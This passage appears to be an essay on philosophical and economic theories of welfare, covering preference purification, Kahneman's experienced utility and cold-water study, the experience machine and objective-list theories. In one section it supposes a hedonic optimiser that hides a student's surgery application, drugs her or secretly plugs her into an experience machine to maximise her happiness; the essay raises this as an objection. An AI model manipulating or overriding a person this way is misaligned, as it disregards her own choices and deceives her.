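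Peter Railton changed the question to what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. This matters because an informed person has different needs. Someone who knows every street in a city has no use for a map, but she would want her lost self to have one. In one of Railton's examples, a traveller who feels ill craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will be hard to digest. A fully informed version of him would want him to drink clear fluids instead. This informed self is a kind of ideal adviser, who shares the traveller's character and wishes him well.

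Railton wanted to keep welfare connected to what a person could care about. In a passage quoted by Heathwood, he says that a good that could not engage a person in any way would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". His adviser meets this condition better than a doctor with a chart would, because the advice comes from the traveller's own concerns. Railton's view also gives an optimiser a reason to question the monk's choice, because the monk might want something else for himself if he had the facts.

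### Doubts about the fully informed self

In the mid-1990s, David Sobel and Connie Rosati doubted that anyone could be fully informed about whole lives, though we can easily imagine the traveller knowing one more fact about milk.

To compare two lives, an adviser apparently needs to know what each is like from the inside. Sobel pointed out that she cannot learn this by living them one after another, since each life would affect how she experienced the next. Someone who has lived in several big cities cannot learn what life is like for an Amish woman who has known no other. The adviser could forget each life before starting the next and regain all the memories at the end. But then she would judge the Amish life as someone who also remembers the others, and it might seem narrower to her than it felt when she lived it. Sobel also worried that such an adviser would see her ordinary self much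 as we might see ourselves after a severe brain injury, and conclude that this self would be better off dead.

Rosati questioned who the adviser would be. How a life feels depends on a person's temperament and sensitivities. To appreciate every life open to a woman, her adviser might need traits that no one person could combine. An adviser who did combine them would be so unlike the woman that it is unclear why the adviser's wishes should have any authority. A timid woman could reasonably ask why it matters what she would want for herself if she were also bold.

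One reply is to require less information. The walker needs one fact about the river, and the man with the cherry allergy needs one fact about the pie. An adviser who supplies only such facts is still recognisably the same person as the one being advised. This reply seems sound for ordinary mistakes, but it doesn't help the monk much, because he is choosing between ways of life and there is no obvious point at which he would know enough about them.

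David Enoch, whose work Heathwood cites among the criticisms of idealised theories, asked why anyone should correct desires. People prefer to read a clock in good light because it helps them get the time right, and the time does not depend on how the clock looks to them. Similarly, if informed desires are better because they are more likely to pick out what is good for a person, then what is good for her does not depend on her desires. A defender can answer that information matters because it lets the walker want or reject the actual river instead of the clean one she imagines. This is a good reason to correct mistakes about what one is choosing, but a weaker reason to require perfect reasoning and a calm state of mind.

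### Better off "as judged by themselves"

Behavioural economists have put the idea of corrected preferences to practical use. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein say they want to make choosers better off, "as judged by themselves". According to Infante and colleagues, Thaler and Sunstein use their cafeteria example to argue that leaving customers to choose on their own is not a coherent policy when the display affects what they take. The cafeteria director therefore has to rely on some idea of what is good for them.

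So that this idea is not merely the director's own, Sunstein and Thaler define a bad decision as one that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. The director should therefore work out what her customers would choose under those conditions and arrange the counter to match. This is preference purification, and it defines error in a similar way to Harsanyi.

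Infante and colleagues notice a tension between the two steps. The argument against leaving customers to choose on their own assumes that their preferences between cake and fruit depend on the display. But the director can aim at their purified preferences only if those preferences do not depend on the display. Otherwise, she would have to arrange the counter before she could find out how to arrange it. Sunstein and Thaler assume that purified preferences do not depend on the display, but they never defend the assumption.

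Sometimes this assumption is harmless. Energy companies sell identical gas and electricity under complicated tariffs, and people often fail to choose the cheapest supplier. Infante and colleagues accept that these are mistakes, since it is reasonable to assume anyone would rather pay less for the same thing. They see no similar ranking for judging a choice between an apple and a Mars bar.

Infante and colleagues also discuss a medical case from Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker. A doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about hypothetical treatments and risks. Bleichrodt and his colleagues would fit a model to the answers that allows for two supposed biases, giving extra weight to losses and treating some probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. They would then set both biases to zero, and the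 doctor would follow the preferences that remain. Infante and colleagues ask what error the patient made. The survey stated the probabilities, and a patient asked how likely a 1% risk was would presumably have said 1%. They object to the doctor claiming that the tidied answers are what the patient wanted all along, though not to her tidying them because she has to act on something.

### The dispute over the inner rational agent

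Infante and colleagues argue that purification treats each human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. The inner agent knows what it wants, but the shell keeps information from it, distorts its reasoning and fails to carry out its decisions. An economist who purifies someone's preferences tries to work out what the inner agent would have done with a better shell. They also argue that psychology provides no evidence that such an agent exists.

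The snack study is one of their examples. When workers are hungry, they notice more how filling a Mars bar is and can imagine hunger more vividly. This explains the workers' choices without treating either snack as the right one. It is also hard to identify the mistake, because the workers know what apples and Mars bars taste like and that they get hungrier as the afternoon goes on.

A defender of purification could use the study to answer this. Read and van Leeuwen interpret their results as showing that people fail to imagine themselves in a different state. A hungry worker choosing a snack that will arrive just after lunch may overestimate how much she will want the Mars bar. If she chooses after lunch, she may underestimate how hungry she will be when a snack arrives late in the day. These are factual mistakes, and someone could correct them without assuming a hidden agent. But on this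 defence, what counts is whatever the worker wants when she eats. If she is on a diet, she might say that she is trying to overrule what her hungry self will want next Tuesday.

Infante and colleagues support their case with a thought experiment. An ordinary man, Joe, takes cake if it is at the front of the counter and fruit if the fruit is at the front. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe except that he has unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control. He knows what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it. The question is whether his choice would still depend on the display. Their argument goes as follows:

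1. The position of the food is no reason to think cake better or worse than fruit, and SuperReasoner knows this.
2. His other reasons may not determine whether the cake's pleasure outweighs the fruit's benefit to his health.
3. If they do not, he has no preference, but like Joe he feels drawn to whatever is at the front.
4. He breaks no rule of reasoning if he takes it.
5. So a person free of every error on Sunstein and Thaler's list could still choose differently when the display changes.

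The argument depends mostly on its second step. One could reject that step by claiming there is always a correct weighting of pleasure against health, but that weighting would need a source other than Joe's attitudes. One could also insist that a rational person must rank every pair of options. SuperReasoner might then have to invent a ranking, and Infante and colleagues reply that an invented ranking would not have been a hidden preference of Joe's.

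An economist might instead identify the inner agent with what psychologists call System 2, the slow and reflective part of the mind, rather than the fast and automatic System 1. Infante and colleagues doubt this will work. System 2 evolved later, and its main role may be to help when System 1 runs into difficulty. If so, there is little reason to expect it to produce a complete set of preferences by itself.

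In *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) questions these criticisms, arguing that purified preferences make sense without an inner agent. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. These facts about the actual Joe are evidence that health matters more to him than sweets, and so that he would prefer the fruit if he were thinking clearly.

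In their rejoinder to Hausman, *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) explain that by an inner rational agent they mean only an assumed capacity to reach, by error-free reasoning, judgements about one's own good that do not change with the context. They think Hausman relies on this capacity too. In their example, Joe cares about his health but also values small pleasures, and he thinks there is a time to keep resolutions and a time to be spontaneous. He regrets the cake when he sees his waistline in the mirror, but in the cafeteria he would regret having to eat the fruit if he had brought too little money for cake. Saying that he really prefers fruit favours his judgement at the mirror over his judgement in the cafeteria. Asking Joe which judgement reflects his true self does not help, because his answer may also depend on where he is.

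This is a good reply if people are like the second Joe. But Hausman described a man whose regrets are consistent. If Joe regretted the cake at the mirror, at work and on his way out of the cafeteria, and never regretted the fruit, an adviser would have fair evidence of what he wanted. How many people resemble each Joe depends partly on how often they disown such choices when someone points them out. Even if most people resembled Hausman's Joe, purification would be a method for particular cases, whereas the cafeteria director serves everyone who comes in.

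Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, tries to avoid the dispute by redefining "rational". On a procedural conception, people are rational if they reach their attitudes by reasoning correctly, which suggests an inner reasoner. On a structural conception, they are rational if their beliefs, intentions and preferences fit together, however they came to have them. He defines a person's purified preferences as those of a version of her who is structurally rational but otherwise as similar to her as possible. Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit over cake, and believes that the choice is up to him. If he also intends to have the cake, his attitudes clash. Replacing that intention with an intention to have the fruit removes the clash without assuming that a better reasoner inside Joe wanted the fruit all along.

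But Joe could also remove the clash by giving up his intention to stay healthy. Each solution changes one attitude, so it is not obvious which version of Joe is closer to the real one. The office worker has the same problem, since she could become consistent by always ticking either "apple" or "Mars bar". Beck suggests breaking such ties with common knowledge about welfare, for example that health is usually good for people. This seems sensible, but the tie-breaker doesn't come from Joe. It also requires a different account of how preferences relate to welfare, because common knowledge about health could add nothing if welfare were only the satisfaction of preferences.

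### Preferences as evidence of welfare

Hausman and McPherson hold that preferences are good evidence of a person's welfare only when they concern that person's own welfare, rest on the relevant facts and are free of flaws in reasoning. Infante and colleagues report that Hausman counts overconfidence, inattention, a bias towards the status quo and addiction among these flaws. When he finds them, he recommends purifying the preferences as far as possible.

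This weaker claim avoids several of the difficulties above. It explains why an adviser might consult preferences that nobody has, since what the walker would want if she knew about the river is a good clue to what would be good for her now. It allows for preferences that have nothing to do with a person's own life. It also fits Enoch's comparison with the clock, because on this account we correct preferences to get a better reading of something else.

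Infante and colleagues ask why an economist who believed in objective welfare would approach it indirectly, through preferences. Defenders of the evidential view can plausibly answer that people's informed preferences reflect information about their own lives that a planner would struggle to collect otherwise.

This view treats preferences as evidence of welfare but does not explain what welfare is, and Hausman doubts that anyone can give a full theory of it. He thinks that health, friendship, happiness and a sense of purpose all contribute to a good life, but that people have only a limited understanding of how these combine. Economists can still use prices to judge whether a new bus route is worth building, since most passengers know what a bus ride does for them. But to judge how far to trust people's preferences in less familiar choices, an optimiser has to check them against some other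 measure of welfare, and Hausman and McPherson offer only widely shared beliefs about what is good for people.

The view also gives up the idea that a person has the final say on what is good for her. Suppose a patient understands an operation and its risks, has thought about it calmly and refuses. If welfare is the satisfaction of informed preferences, she is better off without the operation, and a surgeon who disagrees is mistaken. If her preference is only evidence of what is good for her, the surgeon might be right. He would still have good reason to respect her refusal, but that reason would have to be her right to decide.

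## The view that welfare is how life feels

Hedonists measure welfare by how good a person's life feels to that person, so an adviser can check whether getting what the person prefers would make their life feel better. A surgeon who took this view could ask whether a patient who refuses an operation would be happier with it or without it.

Hedonists can easily explain how people choose against their own welfare. Choosing a life doesn't determine how it will feel, so a person can choose a worse one out of ignorance, weakness, spite or love. The man with the cherry allergy expected pleasure from the pie and became ill. The boy with the gun may do what he wants and still lose years that he would have enjoyed. If the daughter who nurses her father is less happy than she would have been at work, she has made a sacrifice, even though she knew what she was doing and wanted to do it.

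### Experienced utility

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, tried to bring this distinction back into economics. They define "decision utility" as the weight an outcome has in a person's decisions, which economists infer from choices. "Experienced utility" is how the outcome feels, which is roughly what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by "utility" in 1789. In their example, a man with severe amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't care which toaster he uses. An economist who saw only his choices would conclude that the toasters were equally good for him.

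To measure experienced utility, Kahneman and colleagues start with ratings of how a person feels at each moment and add them up over time:

U = ∫₀ᵀ v(u(t)) dt

Here u(t) is the person's rating at time t, with zero for moments that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and T is how long the episode lasts. The function v converts ratings into amounts that we can add. The conversion matters because a pain rated 8 is worse than a pain rated 4 but may not be twice as bad. The formula follows from some technical conditions and these assumptions:

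- Adding a stretch of neutral experience to an episode does not change its total.
- Making any moment feel better never lowers the total.
- Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole, whatever comes before or after.

The proof does not determine which function v is correct. But if we also assume that improving two episodes by the same amount, for the same length of time, never changes which of them is better, then an economist can add up the ratings without converting them.

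The timing of a moment doesn't affect the sum. Becker and Murphy's smoker could discount the future, but in this sum an hour of pain at fifty counts as much as an equally painful hour at twenty.

On this view, the order of the moments makes no difference either, so two lives that contain the same moments are equally good, even if one improves from a miserable start and the other declines towards a miserable end. Many people would much prefer the first. Kahneman and colleagues can reply that the ratings already include the effects of one period on another. A strenuous walk feels different after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a desk, and a person's ratings during the walk would reflect this.

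*Back to Kahneman* raises a doubt about this reply, arguing that the sum works only if the ratings capture everything relevant about each moment and each episode is independent of any others we combine it with, and that such episodes may be hard to find. For example, a gruelling year of training might feel the same whether or not the trainee eventually qualifies. A hedonist has to say that the year itself is equally good for her either way, and that qualifying matters only through how she feels afterwards. This is consistent, but people who think that success can redeem a hard year will not accept it.

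Kahneman and colleagues apply their analysis only where someone has already judged, on other grounds, that experience is a relevant standard. They do not claim that pleasure and pain are all that matter, so a hedonist can use their method but has to argue separately that experience is the right standard for a whole life.

### The cold-water experiment

A short episode of pain is a good place to apply this standard, because most people would agree that less pain is better. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 male students at the University of California to put a hand in painfully cold water. In the short trial, a student kept one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with his other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the experimenter gradually warmed the water to 15°C. Most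 students found the warmer water less painful, but still unpleasant. Nobody told them that the trials would differ, and the experimenters varied which trial came first.

The students then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 (69%) chose the long one. None of them would have chosen it if they had been trying to minimise their pain. When Kahneman and colleagues repeated the experiment with 37 people who did not have to rate their pain during the trials, 24 chose the long trial.

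In the main experiment, the students had turned a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. For 21 of them, the rating fell by at least two points during the extra 30 seconds, and 17 of these students chose the long trial. The other 11 noticed little or no improvement, and only five of them chose the long trial.

The peak-end rule would explain this pattern. According to the rule, people judge a past episode by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its final moment. The episode's length has little effect, which psychologists call duration neglect. Suppose a student rates his pain at 8 throughout the first minute, and it then falls steadily to 4 during the extra 30 seconds. These round figures are close to the 21 students' average ratings at those two points.

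| | Total pain (rating × seconds) | Average of worst and final moments |
|---|---|---|
| Short trial | 480 | 8 |
| Long trial | 660 | 6 |

The long trial contains more pain than the short one but leaves a better memory. It includes everything in the short trial plus another 30 seconds of pain, so its total is worse under any conversion function that counts those seconds as painful.

The same pattern appears in hospitals. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin describe a study of patients in Toronto who rated their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. Patients' later ratings of the whole procedure correlated at 0.67 with the average of their worst and final ratings, but at only 0.03 with the procedure's length, which varied a great deal. In a trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute longer in a randomly chosen half. The extra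 minute was uncomfortable, but for many it was less painful than what came before, and on average these patients remembered the examination more favourably.

Kahneman and colleagues reject one possible defence of the cold-water students, that they accepted more pain to get a better memory. No student mentioned an advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile. Most said the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, which was false, and they nearly always chose the trial they remembered as easier. They could usually say which trial had lasted longer, but did not use this knowledge. When people in other experiments compared descriptions of a long and a short trial side by side, they almost always chose the short one.

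The students therefore seem to have made a mistake. It is clearer than any in the snack study because they relied on a false belief about which trial had hurt more. An adviser who told them so would be correcting them by a standard they already accepted.

Memories matter more in the hospital. If a patient remembers her colonoscopy as bearable, she may be more willing to have another, and an early diagnosis could spare her far more pain than the extra minute caused. Remembering is also an experience. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin give the example of an extended outcome that includes both a safari in Kenya and the slide shows and storytelling that follow it. So even a strict hedonist might tell the doctor to add the extra minute.

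But Kahneman and colleagues expect that few patients would agree in advance to extra pain to improve a memory, while most of those who had been through both versions would prefer to repeat the longer one. They suspect there is no straightforward answer to which preference should have authority. For a hedonist, neither has any authority of its own, and the doctor should do whatever produces the best total balance of pleasure over pain, including later effects.

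### Choosing less happiness on purpose

The cold-water students thought they were choosing the less painful trial. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) examined whether people would choose an option they expected to make them less happy. They surveyed 2,699 people: 1,066 in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 in a nationally representative telephone survey of American adults, and 633 students at Cornell University.

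The surveys used 13 hypothetical scenarios, each with two options. One scenario compared a job that paid $80,000 a year and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night with a job that paid $140,000 but allowed only 6. Most respondents said both which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied with life. Others answered only one of these questions, so that Benjamin and colleagues could check whether answering both distorted the results.

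The two answers agreed 83% of the time on average, but agreement varied widely across choices. Only 5% of the Cornell students who expected either an apple or an orange to make them happier would choose the other fruit. When the choice was between following a passion and taking a more practical career path, 35% of those who expected a difference thought the passion would make them happier but would choose the practical career.

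These departures followed a pattern, with respondents favouring money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. Among the Cornell students, a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status also helped explain choices. The students' own happiness was still by far the best predictor, accounting for 38% of the variation in their choices. Adding 11 other aspects of life raised this only to 41%, but for the choice between passion and career it raised the figure from 24% to 37%.

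Only 7% of the students said that any of these choices was a mistake, and 23% thought they would regret one. But the choices were hypothetical, and the students may have predicted their happiness inaccurately. The difference between choices and predictions was also about a third smaller when separate groups answered the two questions, so asking the same person both questions may exaggerate the difference.

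Later work by the same researchers avoids the problem of hypothetical choices. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* describes a survey they reported in 2014 of students from 23 medical schools, who had ranked the hospital training posts they hoped to get. The rankings matched the students' predictions of happiness and life satisfaction about 70% to 80% of the time. Some students gave priority to prestige or to the place their spouse preferred. By 2018 Kahneman had come to a similar view. He told an interviewer that people want to be satisfied with themselves and their lives, and that this leads them in quite different directions from maximising happiness.

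The surveys are good evidence that people do not aim only at their own happiness. They do not refute hedonism, because hedonism is a theory of what is good for people, which may differ from what they want. A hedonist can plausibly say that a student who takes a post that makes her less happy to be near her husband is making a sacrifice for him. It is less plausible to say that someone who gives up some happiness for more meaningful work is making a sacrifice, because she may well think that her own life will go better as a result.

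### The experience machine

A famous thought experiment tests whether such a person could be right. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined that neuropsychologists could stimulate your brain to give you any experience you wanted. You would think and feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend, while floating in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Nozick asked whether you should plug in for life. His argument against hedonism can be put as follows:

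1. If welfare depends only on how life feels, a life of perfect experiences in the machine would be better for you than your real life.
2. It would not be better for you.
3. So welfare does not depend only on how life feels.

The philosopher Roger Crisp told the New Statesman (2025) that Nozick "apparently shows that hedonism is rubbish". Most people refuse the machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84% of participants were averse to plugging in when the philosopher Dan Weijers gave them Nozick's original scenario. The figure was 71% in a study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven that used a shorter version.

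But people may refuse to enter the machine for reasons unrelated to the value of reality. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, argues that they may dislike risk or be reluctant to leave the life they know. He supports this with a reversed scenario, in which people learn that their lives have been a simulation and decide whether to unplug. Someone who refuses to enter the machine because she values reality should want to leave it. If she would rather keep her current life in both cases, reluctance to change better explains her choices.

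In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers tried to remove these distortions by asking what a stranger called Boris should do. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* reports that 54.5% of 82 participants said Boris should choose the machine life, while 16% of 79 said they would plug into Nozick's machine themselves. Weijers concludes that intuitions about the machine give no strong reason to reject hedonism.

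His results weaken the appeal to a consensus against the machine. But with only 82 participants, 54.5% is statistically indistinguishable from an even split, and nearly half still thought that Boris should not choose the machine. Asking about a stranger may also introduce a distortion. According to *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, some people who refuse the machine for themselves would advise a stranger to enter it permanently. They may be judging the stranger's case more clearly, or they may care less about what he would lose. Nozick's defenders cannot easily blame such inconsistencies on a lack of philosophical training, since the same paper presents evidence that philosophers are not immune to these biases.

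Chad Stevenson suggests that when people answer questions about the machine, they are weighing what they would gain and lose, rather than reporting intuitions about what is good for a person. This would explain why their answers vary so much. One person might refuse because the machine could break down, while another might accept because his present life is miserable.

Parfit's example of the deceived man avoids most of these problems, because nobody in it has to choose between pleasure and reality or leave a familiar life. Hedonists have to say that the deception makes him no worse off. Many people find this hard to believe, and neither risk aversion nor a reluctance to change explains why.

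### Measuring and comparing feelings

Someone who accepts hedonism still needs a way to find out how people feel. Kahneman and colleagues argue that feelings can be measured even though they are private. Loudness is also a private experience, but psychologists can measure it because different people's ratings of loudness vary with the sound in a similar way. The pleasure of drinking sugar solutions and the pain of electric shocks also follow regular patterns. In the colonoscopy study, an observer estimated the discomfort of 53 patients every minute. The average of the observer's highest and final estimates had a correlation of 0.71 with the patients' own later ratings. This suggests that people use broadly similar scales for pain, at least during the same medical procedure.

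Questions about happiness in general are harder to interpret. Benjamin and colleagues asked people what they had in mind when answering survey questions about their welfare. UCLA Anderson Review reports that respondents differed in what they meant by a 6 out of 10, or by a move from 4 to 5. Many included the happiness of family and friends in their answers. Some thought about the present and others about their whole lives. Unemployed people focused on their current misery, while people with jobs were more likely to look beyond a bad year. Part of the gap in reported welfare between the two groups may therefore come from how they understood the question, and a government could misjudge how much support the unemployed need.

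These problems matter less for an adviser helping one person. If Ana reports 4 in her present job and reported 7 in her last one, the adviser can infer that she felt better in the last one without knowing how other people use the scale, provided she has used it consistently. But a planner who can raise either Ana's score from 4 to 5 or Ben's from 7 to 8 needs to know whether the two steps are equal. A person's standards may also shift with experience, so that someone used to hardship reports being content.

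In the Denver survey, people's choices conflicted with their predictions of life satisfaction in 11% of cases, compared with 17% for predictions of happiness. But Benjamin and colleagues regard life satisfaction as more of an evaluation than a feeling. A person can be satisfied with a life that is often unpleasant because she thinks it is worth living that way. An optimiser that switched to life satisfaction because it matched choices better would therefore be moving away from hedonism.

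### Someone who knowingly prefers a less happy life

Suppose a medical student, Maya, can train in surgery or in a quieter specialty. She correctly expects that she would be less happy as a surgeon for the rest of her life, but she still wants to be one because she thinks the work matters more. An economist who purifies preferences would find no mistake to correct and would rank surgery higher.

A hedonic optimiser would rank the quieter post higher. It would count her preference only through its effects on how she feels, such as disappointment at giving up surgery or resentment at being steered away from it. Since she would be happier in the quieter post even allowing for those feelings, the optimiser would try to get her to take it. It might begin with advice. If the advice failed, and its only aim was to maximise her happiness, it could hide the application form for surgery or give her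 a drug that made her lose interest. If an experience machine were available, it could connect her while she slept, so that she woke up believing she was a happy and successful surgeon.

Hedonists can object to treating Maya this way. Kahneman and colleagues say their findings do not support paternalism. They say the value of freedom and the danger of abused power are better reasons for leaving people alone than the claim that people know what is good for them. But these reasons limit what the optimiser may do to Maya without changing what it ranks as best for her.

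Hedonists reject premise 5 of the dilemma because the feelings they count are the person's own. Maya could agree that the feelings are hers but still deny that the target is hers, because she has considered how each post would make her feel and decided that something else matters more.

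## The view that some things are good for people whether or not they want them

Objective list theorists think that when people seriously want something, it is usually because they think it is good. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people want to write a great novel because they think it would be a good thing to do, not because it would satisfy a desire. If this is right, wanting things is not what makes them good for us, and someone who never wanted friends or knowledge may have missed something good.

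### What the lists contain

The legal philosopher John Finnis lists seven basic goods: life (including health), knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, religion and practical reasonableness, which is the ability to use one's intelligence to order one's life. He asks readers whether they agree that, say, having a friend is good in itself, but he doesn't try to prove it, because a proof would have to start from something more basic. He also notes that every society anthropologists have surveyed values human life, friendship and play, though he treats this as a reminder of what people find worthwhile, not as evidence that these things are good.

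Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, proposes that achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue are good for people. Rice (2013), in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, gives loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement and pleasure as examples of such goods. Rice thinks these goods benefit people whatever attitudes people have towards them, and that they need have nothing else in common.

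Fletcher argues that hedonism is itself a list with one item, pleasure. He imagines an ascetic who avoids pleasure for fear of corrupting his soul. Hedonists have to say that any pleasure the ascetic feels is good for him, so they too think that something can be good for a person who doesn't want it.

To test whether something belongs on the list, Fletcher suggests imagining two people with exactly the same goods, then adding the candidate to one person's life. If that person now seems better off, this is some evidence for listing it. The test can mislead, however. Knowledge seems to make people better off, but Fletcher suggests that the benefit may come from achieving a goal or exercising an intellectual virtue, in which case listing knowledge separately would count the same benefit twice.

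### Self-destructive choices without reference to desires

On a list theory, a choice is bad for someone if it leaves her with less of what is on the list than she could have had. The theorist compares the lives open to her and does not need to know which one she wants. The young monk may be choosing badly if he would have had closer friendships and achieved more outside the monastery, even if he would still want to stay after learning all about the alternatives.

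It is less clear whether anything is bad for people in itself. Rice argues in *Objective List Theories and Ill-Being* that false beliefs, unhealthy relationships and failed projects are bad for people only when they have bad effects or prevent people from having real goods. On this account, a woman who spends ten years on a business that fails is worse off because of the stress and because she could have achieved something else in that time, not because of the failure itself.

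Perfectionists appeal to human nature to explain why some things are good for people whether or not they want them. In *Perfectionism* (1993), Thomas Hurka argues that the best life develops the capacities essential to human beings, which he takes to be physical and rational. Knowledge and aims count for more when they organise many others, so a general theory is worth more than a collection of unrelated facts. On this view, a choice is self-destructive if it stunts these capacities. A mathematician who counts blades of grass may learn thousands of facts, but he hardly uses his ability to reason.

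A common objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises against Aristotle's version, is that being a good example of a human being may not be the same as having a life that is good for oneself. A perfectionist could show that the grass-counter is a poor example of a human being without showing that he is badly off. Hurka himself has more recently revived G. E. Moore's doubts about whether "good for" someone means anything beyond "good". Anyone who uses perfectionism as a theory of welfare therefore needs an argument that connects being a good example of a human being with being well off.

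The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum focus on what people are able to do and be, partly because people who have had little may learn to want little. Sen calls the things a person does or is, such as being well nourished, her functionings. Her capability is the range of functionings she could achieve. A person who fasts may eat as little as someone who is starving, but she could eat more, so her fasting is not a deprivation. It does become self-destructive if it permanently damages her health. On this approach, what matters about the monk is whether he could live any other way, not that he stays. If nobody ever taught him a trade, he lacks an important capability even if he is content.

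Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including life, bodily health, play, affiliation with others and control over one's environment. She argues that a just society would bring everyone up to a threshold in each. She offers the list as a basis for political principles and does not claim it is a complete account of welfare. An optimiser that maximised these capabilities would use the list for a purpose she did not intend.

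### Goods that leave a person cold

Railton holds that a person's good must be able to engage him, which creates a problem for list theories. Suppose a planner's list contained only useful work and service to the community. A man who had plenty of both but hated them would count as doing very well. Fletcher agrees that such a list is implausible.

Fletcher's solution is to include only goods that people cannot have without caring about something. A person has to feel affection to have a friend, and has to have aimed at something to achieve it. Fletcher claims that all six goods on his list involve an attitude of this kind. He thinks this explains what attracts people to desire theories without implying that everything they want is good for them. If a man wishes a sick stranger well and she recovers, he has got what he wanted but gained nothing on Fletcher's list.

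This reply works better for friendship than for achievement. A surgeon might aim to save her patients, and save them, but think that she has wasted her life on a career her parents chose. She has the aims that achievement requires but takes no satisfaction in what she has achieved. Fletcher's approach also makes it hard to list health as a good in itself, because people can be healthy without having any attitude towards it. And it limits what an optimiser could do for a loner who wants no friends. Friendship is on Fletcher's list, but nobody can give it to him without changing how he feels about other people.

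Rice accepts that things can benefit people who have no positive attitude towards them. Alwood (2023), in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, argues that every theory of welfare has to allow some alienation. Hedonism implies that an ascetic is alienated from his own good, and the view that welfare is getting what one wants implies the same about an addict who wishes he did not crave his drug. Alienation is therefore a problem for other theories as well as list theories. But the man who hates his useful work seems worse off than any plausible theory should allow, so a list theorist still needs to explain what is wrong with the planner's list.

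Hybrid theories, such as Parfit's composite view, hold that worthwhile things benefit people only if they also enjoy or want them. Suppose we score how worthwhile an activity is and how much a person enjoys it, each from 0 to 10, and multiply the scores. A scholar who is bored by important research gets 9 × 0 = 0. A person who quite enjoys fairly worthwhile work gets 6 × 6 = 36. But someone who delights in counting blades of grass gets 0 × 9 = 0, and it is hard to believe that years of delight do him no good. We could give enjoyment some value of its own, but then enough delight in counting grass would be better for him than a moderately enjoyable career in mathematics.

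Ronald Dworkin held that nothing makes a person's life better unless she endorses it, that is, judges it valuable, whether or not she enjoys it. If people love a misanthrope who thinks love is worthless, their love does not improve his life. Maya might not enjoy surgery much, but she endorses it, so on Dworkin's view it can be good for her. Endorsement is necessary but not sufficient, so the grass-counter may approve of his life and still be wasting it.

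Dworkin allowed that endorsement could come later, as when a child whose parents make her practise the piano grows up to be glad of it. But the endorsement has to be genuine, so an optimiser could not secure it by making someone less able to think critically about what it had done to her.

The condition is most convincing for goods like religion. If a man thinks prayer is empty, making him pray probably does him no good. It is less convincing for health. A man who thinks his eyesight is worthless would still seem better off if an operation saved him from going blind.

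### Putting weights on the list

Even with the right list of goods, optimising welfare requires knowing how much each one matters. Fletcher leaves this open, noting that the goods might all contribute equally, or that some might be necessary for a good life however much a person had of the others.

Suppose Ruth can either stay in her home town or move to a remote research station. An optimiser scores each possible life from 0 to 10 on health, friendship and knowledge, and two advisers propose different weights for these goods.

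| | Staying | Moving | First adviser's weight | Second adviser's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 7 | 6 | 40% | 30% |
| Friendship | 8 | 5 | 35% | 35% |
| Knowledge | 4 | 9 | 25% | 35% |

Staying scores 6.6 and moving 6.4 with the first adviser's weights, but staying scores 6.3 and moving 6.7 with the second's. The advisers agree about the list, all the facts of both lives and the importance of friendship. They disagree only about whether to shift ten percentage points from health to knowledge, and that shift reverses the ranking. If friendship stays at 35%, the ranking changes when the weight on knowledge passes about 28%. It is hard to imagine an argument that would show the right figure to be 27% and not 29%.

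The scores are no better grounded than the weights. Measuring knowledge on a scale that doubles the gap between the two lives has the same effect as doubling the weight on knowledge. Adding up the scores also assumes that extra knowledge can make up for any lack of friendship. If Ruth needs at least a 6 on friendship to have a good life, moving is worse for her whatever the weights.

An optimiser can still rank some options without exact weights. If a third option scored lower on all three goods than staying, it would be worse for Ruth under any weights. Firing the gun is likewise worse for the boy under any weights, because he would lose his health, his friends and everything he might have learned. Sen recommended relying on such partial rankings, and leaving options unranked when their order depends on which reasonable weights are used.

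### When neither option is better

Perhaps Ruth's two lives have no correct ranking. Finnis and others in his tradition hold that the basic goods are incommensurable, meaning that they share no common measure. According to *Does Finnis Get Natural Rights for Everyone* (1999), he thinks nobody can make the most of all of them in one lifetime, so each person must choose a plan of life that favours some at the expense of others.

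Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, applies the word "incommensurable" to options instead of goods. Two options are incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. Options that serve different kinds of good are not always incommensurable. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake serve very different values, but preventing the Holocaust is clearly better.

Philosophers use the small-improvement test to tell incommensurable options from equal ones. Applied to Ruth, it goes like this:

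1. Neither staying nor moving seems better for her.
2. Suppose the research station buys a few more books. Moving is now slightly better than it was.
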